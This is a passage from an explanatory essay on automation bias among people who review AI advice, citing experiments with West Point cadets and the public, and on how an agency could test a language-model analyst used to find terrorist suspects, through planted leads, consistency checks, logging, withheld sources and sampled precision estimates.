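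Reviewers may also show automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn studied this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The researchers then gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong, and said it came from either an AI system or a human analyst. Participants could then change their answers. People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to over-trust it, and those who knew more were less prone to do so.

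Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference.

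This is encouraging and suggests that training helps. But both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. In a search for terrorists, following wrong advice creates a false connection, while rejecting correct advice can mean missing a plotter. Only the first error was rarer among the cadets. Some participants may have rejected correct advice because they were sure of their own answer, which the experiment could not distinguish from distrust of AI.

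The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets could also check the AI's advice against a guide to aircraft wings and tails, whereas an analyst who reads that two men met in Lahore has to open the files to check.

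Better software could make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors when the system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Distrusting software can also cause errors. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the combat system of the American cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

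Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use it, not from the technology. That overstates the case, because the models that misfiled French companies did so without any person's help. Kahn and colleagues note that institutions matter too, since training cannot help if an organisation's procedures tell staff to trust a system more than it deserves. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they say early reports that Lavender's users had only seconds for each name were probably wrong. They think the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that putting a person in the loop can fail for all these reasons, and draws some of its cases from Army and Navy air defence.

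### Tests before deployment

An agency could plant leads with known answers among the real ones. The National Research Council recommended running programs on historical data and having people attack them as terrorists might, and DARPA's contractors hid invented plotters among invented people. For a language-model analyst, the planted leads could include people with no match at all, as Lermen and colleagues did with thousands of people, and the most similar wrong names available, as Han and colleagues did. An agency could also follow Kelly and colleagues in changing details that should not matter, such as the order of the facts in a file, to see whether the answer changes.

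Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that works without knowing the correct answer. The agency asks a model whether two records describe the same man and, separately, whether they describe different men. If the model says yes to both, it must be wrong about one. If two models do this on the same pair of records, they share an error. But the check cannot catch a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent.

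Testing a system on planted false leads can more easily show that it is unreliable than that it is reliable. If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 of these leads, the agency can be fairly sure only that the model's false positive rate is below 0.1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 300,000 would take about 900,000 leads without a mistake.

The second test is to log what happens to every lead, including those that reviewers dismiss. The Justice Department's inspector general recommended a similar count for the NSA's leads. In a trial of a language-model analyst, the log could start on the first day, before anyone has a stake in the results.

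An agency should also withhold one source from the model and use it to check the model's conclusions. For example, phone records could supply the leads and a landlord's account could test them. The source has to be separate in origin, since a foreign agency's file may only repeat what the agency told it, as happened with Maher Arar. The inspector general proposed a similar check for fingerprints when he asked for some second examiners to work without knowing the first examiner's verdict. Kohli likewise argues on statistical grounds that more models cannot replace an independent evaluation, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends better models or grounding answers in sources over taking a vote.

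The last test is the model's precision on the agency's own cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), a paper on finding rare banned posts on online platforms, recommends estimating a model's error rates from a random sample of the material it handles, because a convenient test set can give the wrong rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to use such rates to correct a model's raw totals.

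Suppose a model flags 2,000 of a million people, and a test on human-checked cases estimates its false positive rate at 0.15%. At that rate, about 1,500 of the flags are false and precision is 25%. If the true rate is 0.19%, about 1,900 are false and precision is 5%. Few tests could distinguish those two rates, so an agency would do better to pick 300 of the 2,000 flagged people at random and investigate them all. If 75 were real targets, it could estimate the precision of the whole list at between about 20% and 30%.
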